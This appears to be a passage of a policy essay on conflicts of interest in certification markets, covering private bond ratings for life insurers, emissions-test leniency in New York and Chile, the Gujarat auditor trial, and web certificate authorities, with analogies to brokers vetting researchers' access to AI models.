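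Until 2021 the NAIC sorted bonds into six broad categories, so BB-plus and BB-minus bonds both carried a capital charge of 4.46%. It then introduced a 20-step scale, which cut the charge to 3.15% for BB-plus and raised it to 6.02% for BB-minus. On $100 million of bonds, an insurer now needs $2.87 million less capital at BB-plus than at BB-minus, which saves it about $287,000 a year if capital costs 10% a year. The reform matched charges more closely to risk, provided the ratings were right, but it also gave insurers a reason to want every extra notch.

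An insurer can benefit from a generous private rating even when it knows the bond is risky. It can collect the higher yield of a risky bond while holding only the capital required for a safer one. If enough such bonds fail, the insurer may have too little capital to pay its policyholders, who never saw the ratings. The investors who once paid S&P wanted help avoiding bad bonds, so S&P had a financial reason to be strict. Likewise, having developers pay an access broker would make the broker strict only if the developers wanted strict vetting.

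### The buyers and their agencies

Life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated bonds in 2018 and $481 billion in 2025, a rise from 1.5% to 12.2% of their bond portfolios. These figures come from *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), a study of about 650 life insurers by Li, Oh and Ricciardi, as reported in Swedroe's *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*. Insurers owned by private equity firms had a share about 10 percentage points above the industry average. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* gives 24% for Athene, which Apollo owns, and 36% for Everlake, which Blackstone owns.

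Moody's, S&P and Fitch account for about 95% of outstanding ratings from recognised agencies, but they issue few of life insurers' private ratings. KBRA, Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones together supply about 86% of those, according to Swedroe's account of the Columbia study. International Monetary Fund figures reported by Institutional Investor show that the three large agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by smaller specialised firms rose from about 2,000 to about 7,000.

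When Egan-Jones still depended on investors' subscriptions, changes in its ratings moved bond yields more than changes in S&P's did. A reputation for warning investors is a weaker safeguard against inflated ratings in a market where the investor may prefer a higher rating and nobody else sees it.

Li and colleagues criticise Egan-Jones and the other two agencies as a group. They argue that these agencies face weaker pressure to protect their reputations, and report that the agencies' analysts have less experience and fewer advanced degrees than those at the large agencies. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who work for KBRA, reply that the staffing data come from third-party websites and that nobody has linked them to rating accuracy. They add that the large agencies had many very experienced analysts before 2008. KBRA has an interest in the dispute, but the reply is fair. Li and colleagues'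 main dataset also does not identify which agency rated each bond, so it cannot show whether Egan-Jones was more lenient than KBRA, or whether either was more lenient than Moody's would have been.

### More losses at the same grade

Insurers tell regulators whether a bond's grade comes from a public rating, a private letter or the NAIC's own office, so Li and colleagues could compare bonds with the same grade from different sources. A privately rated bond was about twice as likely as a publicly rated bond of the same grade to be impaired within a year, meaning that the insurer had to write it down because it no longer regarded a credit loss as temporary. The Royal Gazette notes that the loss rates were still below 1%, in years that were fairly calm for borrowers, and that the paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

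Privately rated bonds might do worse because weaker companies use private ratings. Comparing bonds from the same issuer removes much of that problem. Swedroe reports that the gap was larger in this comparison, with impairments among speculative bonds 4 to 7 percentage points more frequent for the privately rated ones. Agencies downgraded about 3.5% of bonds in an average year, but the rate was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower for bonds with private ratings.

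The upgrades are hard to explain by bond quality alone. Among bonds that the NAIC's own office had graded, those that moved to a private rating had their grade raised more than four times as often as lowered, while those that moved to a public rating were raised and lowered about equally often. If the NAIC's analysts were simply harsh, public ratings should have produced mostly upgrades too. Insurers and issuers probably sought a private rating when they expected it to help.

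The difference in accuracy disappeared for bonds that had a private rating at one insurer and a public rating at another. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that public scrutiny keeps agencies accurate, since an agency that rates such a bond privately knows that someone can compare its rating with a public one. But only 1.7 to 3.4% of privately rated bonds also had a public rating in any given year, and these bonds may have been unusual in other ways, since an issuer with something to hide would be less likely to want a public rating.

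Drexler and Polacek measured default instead of impairment. They counted a bond as defaulted once an insurer reported it in the NAIC's lowest category, which also includes bonds in severe distress. Among investment-grade bonds bought from 2020 to 2024, 0.43% of those with private ratings defaulted each year by this measure, compared with 0.09% of those with public ratings. Among speculative bonds bought in the same period, the rates were almost the same, at 0.80% for private ratings and 0.87% for public ones.

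They then adjusted for features such as maturity, seniority and whether the bond was a private placement (a bond sold directly to a few investors). Privately rated bonds still had a default rate 0.5 percentage points higher overall, which they equate to about one notch of rating inflation. The difference was 1.3 points, or about three notches, in the safer half of the sample, which they split at BBB-plus. They found no difference in the riskier half.

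Both studies found that private ratings understate risk, but Li and colleagues found the largest gap among speculative bonds, while Drexler and Polacek found it among safer ones. The disagreement may be partly due to different measures and partly due to chance, since only 64 privately rated bonds in the Chicago sample defaulted. The evidence that private ratings are too generous on average is stronger than any estimate of how many notches too high a particular bond's rating is.

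### Privacy and illiquidity as explanations

Insurers that use private ratings say that the standards are rigorous and that their only aim is to keep sensitive information private. Private Equity Wire reports that the agencies say they use consistent methods for private and public ratings. On their account, a higher yield does not show that a grade is wrong. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) argues that the extra yield is largely an illiquidity premium, which compensates investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell. A life insurer that expects to hold a bond until it matures can collect this premium at little cost.

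A rating measures the risk of default but not how easily a bond will sell, so the objection is serious for anyone who infers inflated ratings from yields. Drexler and Polacek designed their study around it. They found that insurers earned 1.26 percentage points more on new purchases of privately rated bonds than on otherwise similar bonds with the same public grade. That is about the difference in yield between public grades of A-minus and BBB-minus, which are three notches apart. If all of it reflected hidden default risk, private ratings would be three notches too high.

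The estimate of the part due to illiquidity comes from insurers' sales of bonds they already held. A bond is illiquid if an insurer has to accept a much lower price to sell a large amount of it. Selling the whole of an issue that life insurers held raised the yield a buyer demanded by 0.36 points more for a privately rated bond than for a publicly rated one. A wider gap between the original price and the resale price added another 0.11 points, though this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The two add up to 0.47 points.

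For default risk, they noted that the overall 0.5-point difference in default rates was close to the historical three-year difference between BBB and BBB-minus companies. Investors demanded 0.57 points more yield for BBB-minus. By this estimate, hidden default risk and illiquidity would account for roughly similar amounts, together 1.04 of the 1.26 points.

The illiquidity estimate of 0.47 points depends on an extreme sale, however. For an insurer selling a tenth of an issue, the same figures give about 0.15 points. On the other hand, sellers who need cash usually sell whatever is easiest to sell, so the bonds that were sold were probably more liquid than the rest. Some of the illiquidity may also come from the private rating itself, because a buyer who cannot see or does not trust the grade will pay less.

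The extra yield also varied widely by type of bond. It was 2.22 points for publicly issued corporate bonds with private ratings but only 0.59 points for private placements, which made up about half of the privately rated securities in the sample. For privately placed asset-backed securities, it was indistinguishable from zero. The defence is therefore more plausible for ordinary private placements than for publicly issued bonds, where secrecy is also harder to justify.

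Illiquidity cannot explain why more of the bonds defaulted. The difference in default rates disappeared when Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same yield at purchase, so buyers seem to have understood the risk. They conclude that the inflated grades are mainly a problem for regulation. The insurers had paid prices that reflected the real risk, but the formula for their capital requirements used the letter grade.

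### The capital reform as a test of motives

The 2021 reform let both research teams test why insurers used private ratings, because it raised capital charges much more for some insurers than for others, depending on which bonds they already owned. Insurers with many BB-minus bonds lost, while those with many BB-plus bonds gained. If insurers used private ratings to protect confidential information, winners and losers should have used them about equally. If insurers used the ratings to reduce their capital charges, the losers should have used them more.

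Drexler and Polacek calculated each insurer's gain or loss from the new charges using the bonds it held at the end of 2017, because the NAIC had disclosed the charges that year and insurers could adjust their holdings before they took effect. Among insurers with more than $1 billion of assets, those facing larger increases in charges put a larger share of their assets into privately rated bonds. The difference was already visible in 2018 and greatest in 2021. Small insurers showed no clear response, perhaps because they had fewer staff to plan around the rule. Li and colleagues also found that insurers facing larger increases favoured private ratings, especially for speculative bonds.

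These results support each other less than two independent tests would, because both rely on the same reform and the same kind of regulatory filings. The insurers that lost from the reform had also chosen the riskiest bonds within each old category. Such insurers seek yield and might have moved into private credit without the reform. The effect peaked in the year the new charges began, which makes the capital explanation more convincing, but its early appearance in 2018 fits both explanations.

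By 2025 the difference between winners and losers had disappeared. Drexler and Polacek suggest that new disclosure requirements made inflated ratings harder to obtain. But total holdings of privately rated bonds kept growing, so the winners may instead have caught up.

### How much capital is missing

Li and colleagues estimated that private ratings understated risk by 2.5 to 3.3 notches. To be cautious, they lowered every private rating by only two notches and recalculated the capital charges. Swedroe reports that insurers would then have needed an average of $4.5 billion more capital in each year from 2021 to 2025. He also gives a five-year total of $22.6 billion, but this overstates the shortfall because an insurer that is $10 million short in each of five years needs $10 million more capital, not $50 million.

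Using the paper's own tables, Cox and colleagues put the amount at about $4 billion, or roughly 0.5% of the industry's capital. They also object to applying the same two notches to every bond when the strongest evidence concerned speculative bonds, which make up about a tenth of the privately rated total. Drexler and Polacek's result for safer bonds weakens that objection, but the $4 billion is still calculated from assumptions about what accurate grades would have been.

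The sum is small for the industry and would not by itself threaten most insurers. It matters more for insurers whose holdings are concentrated in these bonds. Everlake's share of privately rated assets was three times the average, so the same adjustment could take a much larger part of its capital, depending on which bonds it held. The figure also comes from years with few losses.

### The NAIC's attempt to stop treating all agencies alike

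In 2024, before either study, the NAIC's own analysts reported that private grades seemed much higher than those its valuation office would give. They warned that relying on the private grades could leave insurers short of capital, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024).

Its first measures concerned documents. From the 2019 filings onwards, insurers had to show proof of each private rating on newer bonds, and since 2022 they have had to submit the agency's written reasons. Since January 2024, an insurer that cannot produce those reasons must treat the bond as if it had a CCC rating, with a capital charge of 23.8%. An insurer with a complete report avoids this penalty even if the grade is generous. Li and colleagues found that a 2020 change that gave regulators more detailed private grades did not measurably improve the grades' accuracy.

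In 2024 the NAIC also decided to let its analysts challenge an individual rating. They could compare the bond with similar ones rated by other agencies, apply their own method, or check whether its yield was unusually high for its grade. The yield check should catch many inflated ratings, because yields predicted defaults well in the Chicago study, but it would also flag sound bonds that are hard to sell. Drexler and Polacek say this power took effect in January 2026, while KBRA reports that the NAIC delayed it.

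Challenging ratings one at a time also requires staff. Swedroe reports that the volume of privately rated securities the valuation office had to review grew more than tenfold after 2018, while its number of analysts barely changed. The number of reviews it failed to finish by its year-end deadline rose from about 800 to more than 2,000.

A broader plan would assess the agencies themselves. At present, an A from one recognised agency counts the same as an A from any other. The NAIC hired the accounting firm PwC in June 2025 to help develop a due diligence framework, and published a draft for comment on May 4, 2026. Under the draft, the NAIC would examine each agency's ratings using statistics and qualitative review, concentrating on areas where ratings matter most to insurers or seem least reliable. One stated aim is to translate the agencies' grades into NAIC designations consistently. Taken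 literally, this aim implies that an agency's BBB should carry the capital charge for BB if its BBB bonds default as often as other agencies' BB bonds.

Under such a system, insurers and issuers could still hire the most lenient agency, but they would have less reason to do so because its grade would reduce insurers' capital charges by less. The NAIC would need data on enough defaults to tell leniency from bad luck, which would be difficult to get for small agencies and highly rated bonds.

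Insurers, rating agencies and trade groups sent about 90 pages of objections (Hilton, 2026, *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan*). On August 12, the working group in charge asked for a revised version (NAIC, 2026, *Meeting Summary Report*). It took comments on the new draft until October 26. In early November, Mayer Brown described the framework as still a proposal, which the group hoped to finish for adoption before the end of 2026.

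Even if the plan were adopted promptly, little would change at first. The NAIC has said that the plan would include provisional acceptance of existing agencies for 36 months after implementation, subject to conditions. If implementation began in January 2027, agencies that insurers already use could keep that status until January 2030.

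## Vehicle inspections and factory audits

Vehicle inspectors and pollution auditors decide whether their clients pass or fail, as an access broker would, and the clients want to pass. If they pass a client wrongly, most of the harm falls on people who breathe the exhaust or live downstream of the factory and had no say in choosing the inspector or auditor.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private businesses, including repair shops, petrol stations and car dealers, to test vehicle emissions. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations cannot compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) argues that they compete by being lenient. A grateful customer may bring in far more money than the test does. For example, servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost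 an estimated $2,200 a year, and about half of the charge for such work is typically gross profit.

Leniency in these inspections means cheating. The inspector reads fault codes from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase those codes before the test. The computer must then complete self-checks while someone drives the car, and the car fails if too many are incomplete. Stations that cheat run some risk of losing their licences. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

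Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks), and found an average of 1.6. They compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each additional station nearby was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher. Since 7% of cars failed, that is equivalent to about one fewer failure in every 80. The increase seemed to be roughly three times as large as this average for the first nearby competitor.

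A difference this small could easily reflect something other than cheating, such as better-kept cars in busy areas. One check is to look at cars on which cheating was easier. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete self-checks, while newer cars were allowed only one, so a mechanic who had erased the codes was more likely to get an older car through. An extra competitor was associated with a 0.25-point rise in the pass rate for older cars and no rise for newer ones. This fits the cheating explanation, although older cars may also vary more in how well they are maintained.

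Another check used 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or utility vans, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby, but they fell by about 0.8 points per neighbouring station, which competition cannot explain. The fleets in areas with more stations probably differed in ways that the adjustments missed, so this check is weaker support than it first appears.

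The effect of competition also disappeared for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. It was stronger for stations in their first year of business, which had few regular customers. But the estimates suggest that new stations were stricter than established ones when they had fewer than five competitors nearby, and more lenient only when they had five or more. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that competition caused the higher pass rates, because the number of stations in an area is not random.

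### Where motorists go after a failed test

The New York study also found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that California motorists were 30% more likely to return to a station where they had passed than to one where they had failed. It estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a station about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit. An earlier version, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, put the loss for an independent garage at 5.6 inspections a month.

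A station could make money immediately by failing a car, because over 90% of owners had a failed car retested at the same place, often after paying for repairs there. Economists usually worry that mechanics will invent faults for this reason. In emissions testing, the hope of repeat business gives stations a reason to pass cars instead. This protects motorists from unnecessary repairs, but it also encourages stations to overlook real faults, because leniency can earn them a good reputation among customers.

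Motorists could find lenient stations even though regulators had kept stations' failure rates from being published. Stations that failed more cars attracted fewer customers, and Hubbard found that motorists behaved as though they knew the results of a small number of inspections. Researchers applying to access brokers could likewise learn from a few colleagues which broker asked the fewest questions.

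Hubbard (1998) compared inspections at private stations with state officials' roadside tests of randomly chosen cars. After adjusting for the type of car, he concluded that private inspectors' help cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. Inspectors' help may not explain the whole gap, because drivers can have their cars tuned before a scheduled test but not before a random roadside one. Dealers did not pass more of the newer cars whose repairs were under warranty. This suggests inspectors helped only when the customer would have had to pay for repairs, but owners with free repairs also had less reason to have their cars tuned beforehand.

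### The arrival of a first competitor in Chile

If private stations were passing half of the cars that should have failed, it seems odd that an extra competitor made so little difference in New York. This may be because nearly every station there already had competitors. A station with no rival within two blocks may have several within a short drive, so the study compared stations facing a lot of competition with stations facing slightly more.

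Chile allows a better comparison because its government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market, and about half of the markets have only one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to study what happened when the government let in another firm. At existing stations, the pass rate for the whole inspection, covering emissions and safety, rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so the failure rate roughly halved. The effect was largest where there had been only one firm, and further entrants added little.

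Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms already competed, and found almost no effect of competition, despite other evidence that stations there were passing cars they should have failed. The small American estimates are therefore poor evidence that competition is harmless, since the damage may occur with the first competitor or two.

Pass rates in Chile began rising at least six months before new stations opened. Barahona and colleagues suggest that existing stations, which knew about the new competitors up to a year ahead, were building a reputation for easy passes. Other conditions in those markets may also have been changing, since the government mostly added stations where the number of cars was growing. An influx of cleaner cars cannot explain the higher pass rates, because the study followed the same vehicles over time. But growing traffic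 might account for some of the 20% increase in air pollution that the study found after new stations opened.

A Chilean station charges for the inspection whether or not the car passes, so a station with no competitors gains little by passing a car that should fail. An access broker that earned a fee only for each researcher it placed would have a reason to lower its standards even if it had no competitors.

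### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to both the factory and the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, the court required auditors to renew their certification every two years, allowed it to be revoked for false reports, and barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row. The European Union later required a similar rotation of some rating agencies.

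These rules did not produce honest reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the scheme, cost about $800, but factories reported paying an average of about $480. Some auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200. At such prices, auditors were probably inventing some measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the accuracy of auditors' reports by sending independent teams to repeat the measurements. For airborne particles from boilers, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, a range that shows compliance without looking suspiciously clean, and 7% above the limit. The independent teams found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

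### The four parts of the Gujarat trial

Working with the pollution control board, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system on all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 factories for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The trial covered the audits of 2009 and 2010, and the new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to accept it. As under Franken's proposal for rating agencies, the factory could not replace a strict auditor, and the auditor could not win more work by being lenient.
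- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool of money raised for the study. The fee covered the cost of a proper audit and did not depend on the result.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not where or when it would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

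Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent teams to repeat measurements under both systems. The table shows roughly what share of readings were within the legal limit, across all pollutants.

| System | Repeat measurements within the limit | Auditors' readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| Assigned auditor, central payment and repeat checks | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

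False reports of compliance thus fell by about 80%. But for airborne particles, auditors in the new system still reported readings just under the limit for 39% of factories, while the repeat measurements showed only 14% in that range.

The same auditors reported differently under the two systems, so the difference was not simply due to more honest auditors volunteering for the new one. Nine firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other, and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at a factory where the auditor had been assigned.

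### The change in pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution directly at factories under both systems. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. At factories that discharged waste water without further treatment, a standard measure of organic pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre, while the limit was 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would lower that average by about 60 milligrams per litre, which would help the river but still leave it far above the limit. The dirtiest factories also had the most to fear from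 an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off power or water in less than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

The average reduction depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers believe those readings were real because the same factories had poor records and other bad samples.

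### Which part of the reform worked

The trial shows that the four parts worked in combination, but not how much each contributed. Every factory in the new system got an assigned auditor, central payment and repeat checks at the same time, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Auditors also earned more than under the old system, so they had more to lose if the board removed them.

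The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception, because it began a year later. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This suggests the bonus made auditors more candid, although anything else that changed for those factories at the start of the second year could also explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that repeat checks work, because auditors' reports under the old system became more accurate after a surprise visit showed them that someone might check those reports too.

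Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform probably depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor paid from a central pool would want to seem lenient so that more factories picked it. If auditors were assigned but not checked, they could skip the measurements and keep the money, or take a bribe. New York's emissions tests support part of this reasoning, since the state fixed the price of a test but motorists could still choose the station.

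The board's leaders approved a permanent version in 2012, according to 3ie (2019), the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which helped fund the trial. The new rules took effect in January 2015 and included random assignment, a fee set in advance and rechecks by academic experts. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from J-PAL, the research network that helped run the trial, describes the rules as part of what the trial had tested. There appears to be no published evaluation of how they have worked since. Duflo and colleagues raised the risk that over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might begin to collude with the auditors, and that risk remains open.

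### Measuring smoke and judging research

The repeat checks in Gujarat were possible because a second team could take the same reading at the same chimney and compare it with the legal limit. Pollution varies from day to day, but chance is unlikely to explain why an auditor's readings are too low across nine pollutants and several factories.

No instrument can measure whether a biologist's project justifies access to a model with reduced safeguards. A second panel could review the same application, but careful reviewers will sometimes disagree. Suppose a panel would reject 20% of a strict broker's approvals through such disagreement alone, and 30% of a lenient broker's. If it reviewed 20 approvals from each, it would reject an average of four from the strict broker and six from the lenient one. But about one time in five, it would reject six or more of the strict broker's approvals by chance.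 Tying pay to these results would often punish the wrong broker, and it would encourage brokers to guess what the panel would say.

Some of a broker's work can be checked objectively, like a car's emissions. A second team could reconfirm an applicant's identity and employer, or check that her credentials expired on the right date. Regulators could also test brokers undercover. In California, undercover officials rigged cars to fail inspection, took them to stations, and cited any station that passed one without repairs. Regulators could similarly send a broker a fake application with a forged letter from an employer. This would reveal careless identity checks, but not whether the broker was too lenient with real scientists who had weak reasons for wanting access.

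## Certificate authorities for websites

One careless certificate authority can endanger websites that never hired it. A careless vehicle inspector, by contrast, lets some dirty cars onto the road but doesn't make the cars that other inspectors test any dirtier. Access brokers would pose the same risk as certificate authorities if several of them could admit researchers to the same model. A thief who got in through the laxest broker could copy the model, however well the other brokers guarded it.

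### How a browser decides which sites to trust

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. The site sends a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a public key. Anyone can use this key to encrypt a message to the site, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. An impostor could publish their own key under the bank's name, so a certificate authority checks whoever applies for a certificate before signing it.

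A browser accepts a website's certificate if the chain of signatures leads back to an authority on a built-in list, called a root store (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, 2024). Apple, Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, each run a programme to decide which authorities to list. To be listed, an authority must pass audits and keep its main signing key offline in a secure place. Website owners choose their authority, and for a long time nearly all of them paid it. Visitors rarely know which authority a site uses.

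Any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any website. If an attacker tricks or hacks a small authority into signing one for google.com and can redirect the victims' traffic, he can impersonate Google, even if Google buys its certificates elsewhere. Suppose there are 100 authorities, and each has a 1% chance of a serious lapse in a given year. The chance that at least one has a lapse is 63.4%. If a website owner's business led one authority to cut its risk to 0.5%, the overall chance would fall only to 63.2%. Website owners therefore have little reason to pay for a careful authority.

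### Lighter checks and common rules

*Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, by Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues, describes three levels of checking that certificate authorities offer. For a domain-validated certificate, the applicant only has to show control of the site's domain name, for instance by replying to an e-mail. For organisation validation and extended validation, the authority also checks who is behind the site, by telephone, letter or a meeting. The browser makes an encrypted connection in every case, so an owner who only wants encryption has no reason to pay for more than the lightest check.

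Several researchers thought this had caused a race to the bottom, but Asghari and colleagues found little price competition in the early 2010s. GoDaddy sold extended-validation certificates for about a tenth of the market leaders' price but had only about 5% of that market. It had 40% of the market for domain-validated certificates, perhaps because it could sell them with web hosting.

Authorities that charged more were not necessarily more secure. Large customers paid the leading authorities for billing and management tools, and for a well-known name they could point to if something went wrong. They also expected browser makers to hesitate to remove an authority that so many websites used. Customers could not tell how secure an authority was, so an authority gained little by spending more on security.

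Certificate authorities largely set their own standards until 2012, according to *WebPKI and Non-Governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Srivastava and Mueller, 2023). In November 2011 the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of authorities and browser makers, adopted common minimum rules that took effect on July 1, 2012. The rules covered identity checks, the authorities' security, audits and the cancellation of bad certificates. The CA/Browser Forum (2011) announced that authorities responsible for more than 94% of valid public certificates had committed to follow them. These included Symantec and Entrust, which browser makers later removed for breaking their commitments. *Baseline Requirements For Publicly Trusted Certificates 1.0* (CA/Browser Forum, 2011) states that the rules would not bind any authority until the makers of browsers and similar software adopted and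 enforced them.

### The collapse of DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a small Dutch authority whose customers included government bodies, lawyers and notaries. An intruder entered the outer part of its network on June 17, 2011, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar found false certificates on July 19, after it repaired a routine test that had stopped working. It cancelled the ones it found and by the end of the month believed the problem was under control, according to *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's report on its investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the government.

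DigiNotar had missed a false certificate for google.com. In August someone used it to intercept traffic between Google and its users, almost all of them in Iran, probably exposing their e-mails and passwords. The attack became public on August 28, when a Gmail user posted a warning from his browser, Google's Chrome. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, so a similar attack on another company might have lasted longer. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses and at least 531 false certificates.

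The intruder had tampered with the records on DigiNotar's servers, so nobody could tell which of its other certificates were genuine. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company on September 3, and browser makers removed it from their lists of trusted authorities. A court declared the company bankrupt on September 20. DigiNotar's customers had about a week to find and replace tens of thousands of certificates, while officials worried that government services would go offline.

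DigiNotar neglected its own security rather than lowering its standards to please a client. It had failed to install 30 critical updates, for example, yet it had passed its periodic audits. It therefore resembles an access broker that skimps on security requirements more than one that approves weak applications. The same intruder appears to have attacked Comodo, a much larger authority, in March 2011, but Comodo stayed on the lists. Asghari and colleagues concluded that the market leaders were more or less too big to fail. If browser makers had removed one overnight, a large part of the web would have stopped working.

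### Public logs of certificates

The attacks on Comodo and DigiNotar led Google to create Certificate Transparency, according to *F-PKI* (2021), a proposal for a more flexible trust system. Under Certificate Transparency, an authority submits a new certificate to a public log and gets back a signed timestamp. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without a valid timestamp. *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) describes the logs as auditable and append-only, meaning that anyone can check them and operators cannot quietly delete entries.

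A company can search the logs for its own name and report any certificates it didn't request, so it may catch a false one without knowing which authorities are careless. An attacker can hide a false certificate from the company by keeping it out of the logs, but browsers that require a timestamp will then reject it.

The logs expose a false certificate only after an authority has issued it, and only if somebody checks them. They are less useful for judging how carefully an authority checked a customer who actually requested the certificate.

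### The removal of Symantec

In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec, the largest commercial authority, had issued an extended-validation certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla mailing list drew attention to more questionable Symantec certificates, some for domains whose owners had not requested them. HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017) put the number of improperly issued certificates at more than 30,000, whereas Google, in a later announcement, referred only to "numerous" certificates that broke the common rules.

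That announcement, Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), gives a more serious reason for the removal. Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was deficient. An access broker that wanted to process applications cheaply would be tempted to outsource in the same way.

Google proposed sanctions against Symantec in March 2017 and, after a long public debate, settled on a plan in late July. Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Symantec's old systems on December 1, 2017. In April 2018 it would reject certificates from those systems issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 nearly all the rest. Other browser makers also acted. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from Chromium, the project behind Chrome, calls the removal a consensus across browsers. Symantec sold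 its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert.

The removal showed that even the largest authority could lose browsers' trust, but it took more than a year and was hard on customers. A website owner who renewed a certificate through Symantec's old systems in the autumn of 2017 had to replace it again within about a year. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned that sites that did not replace their certificates would stop working in Chrome.

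### Entrust and the removals that followed

Entrust was one of the oldest authorities. Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) describes persistent problems going back to 2020, which had already brought Entrust into conflict with Mozilla. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, published on June 27, 2024, cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust lost its place among trusted authorities because it kept making mistakes and did not fix their causes, rather than through a disaster like DigiNotar's. Google did not accuse it of letting in an attacker.

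Chrome rejected Entrust certificates with a log timestamp later than November 11, 2024, but continued to accept older ones until they expired. A website owner who bought a 398-day certificate, the longest then allowed, on November 1 could use it until December 2025 and then buy the next one elsewhere. Entrust could not evade the cut-off by backdating new certificates, because the timestamp came from the log. According to DigiCert, which was competing for Entrust's customers, Apple and Mozilla imposed their own cut-offs later in November 2024.

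This method makes removal a more credible threat, because browser makers can end an authority's new business without shutting down its customers' websites. It works only if the older certificates are probably genuine. Browser makers could not have used it with DigiNotar, because any of its existing certificates might have been false.

Google used the same method against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. It announced the decision on May 30, 2025, with a cut-off of July 31. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites patterns of concerning behaviour over the previous year.

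The removals in 2026 seem to have been mostly maintenance. In April, Mozilla retired some root certificates because they were old, their operators had asked it to, or they no longer suited their purpose (Wilson, 2026, *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*). Chrome was due to drop three of DigiCert's roots on July 1 because Google now requires authorities to use separate roots for websites. According to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026), website certificates issued from those roots before that date would work until they expired.

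### Which standards rose and which fell

Authorities now follow common rules, and outsiders can see the certificates they issue in public logs. An authority that repeatedly breaks the rules can lose its business even without proof that a user was harmed. It is hard to tell how much rarer false certificates have become, because no comparable public record existed before the logs.

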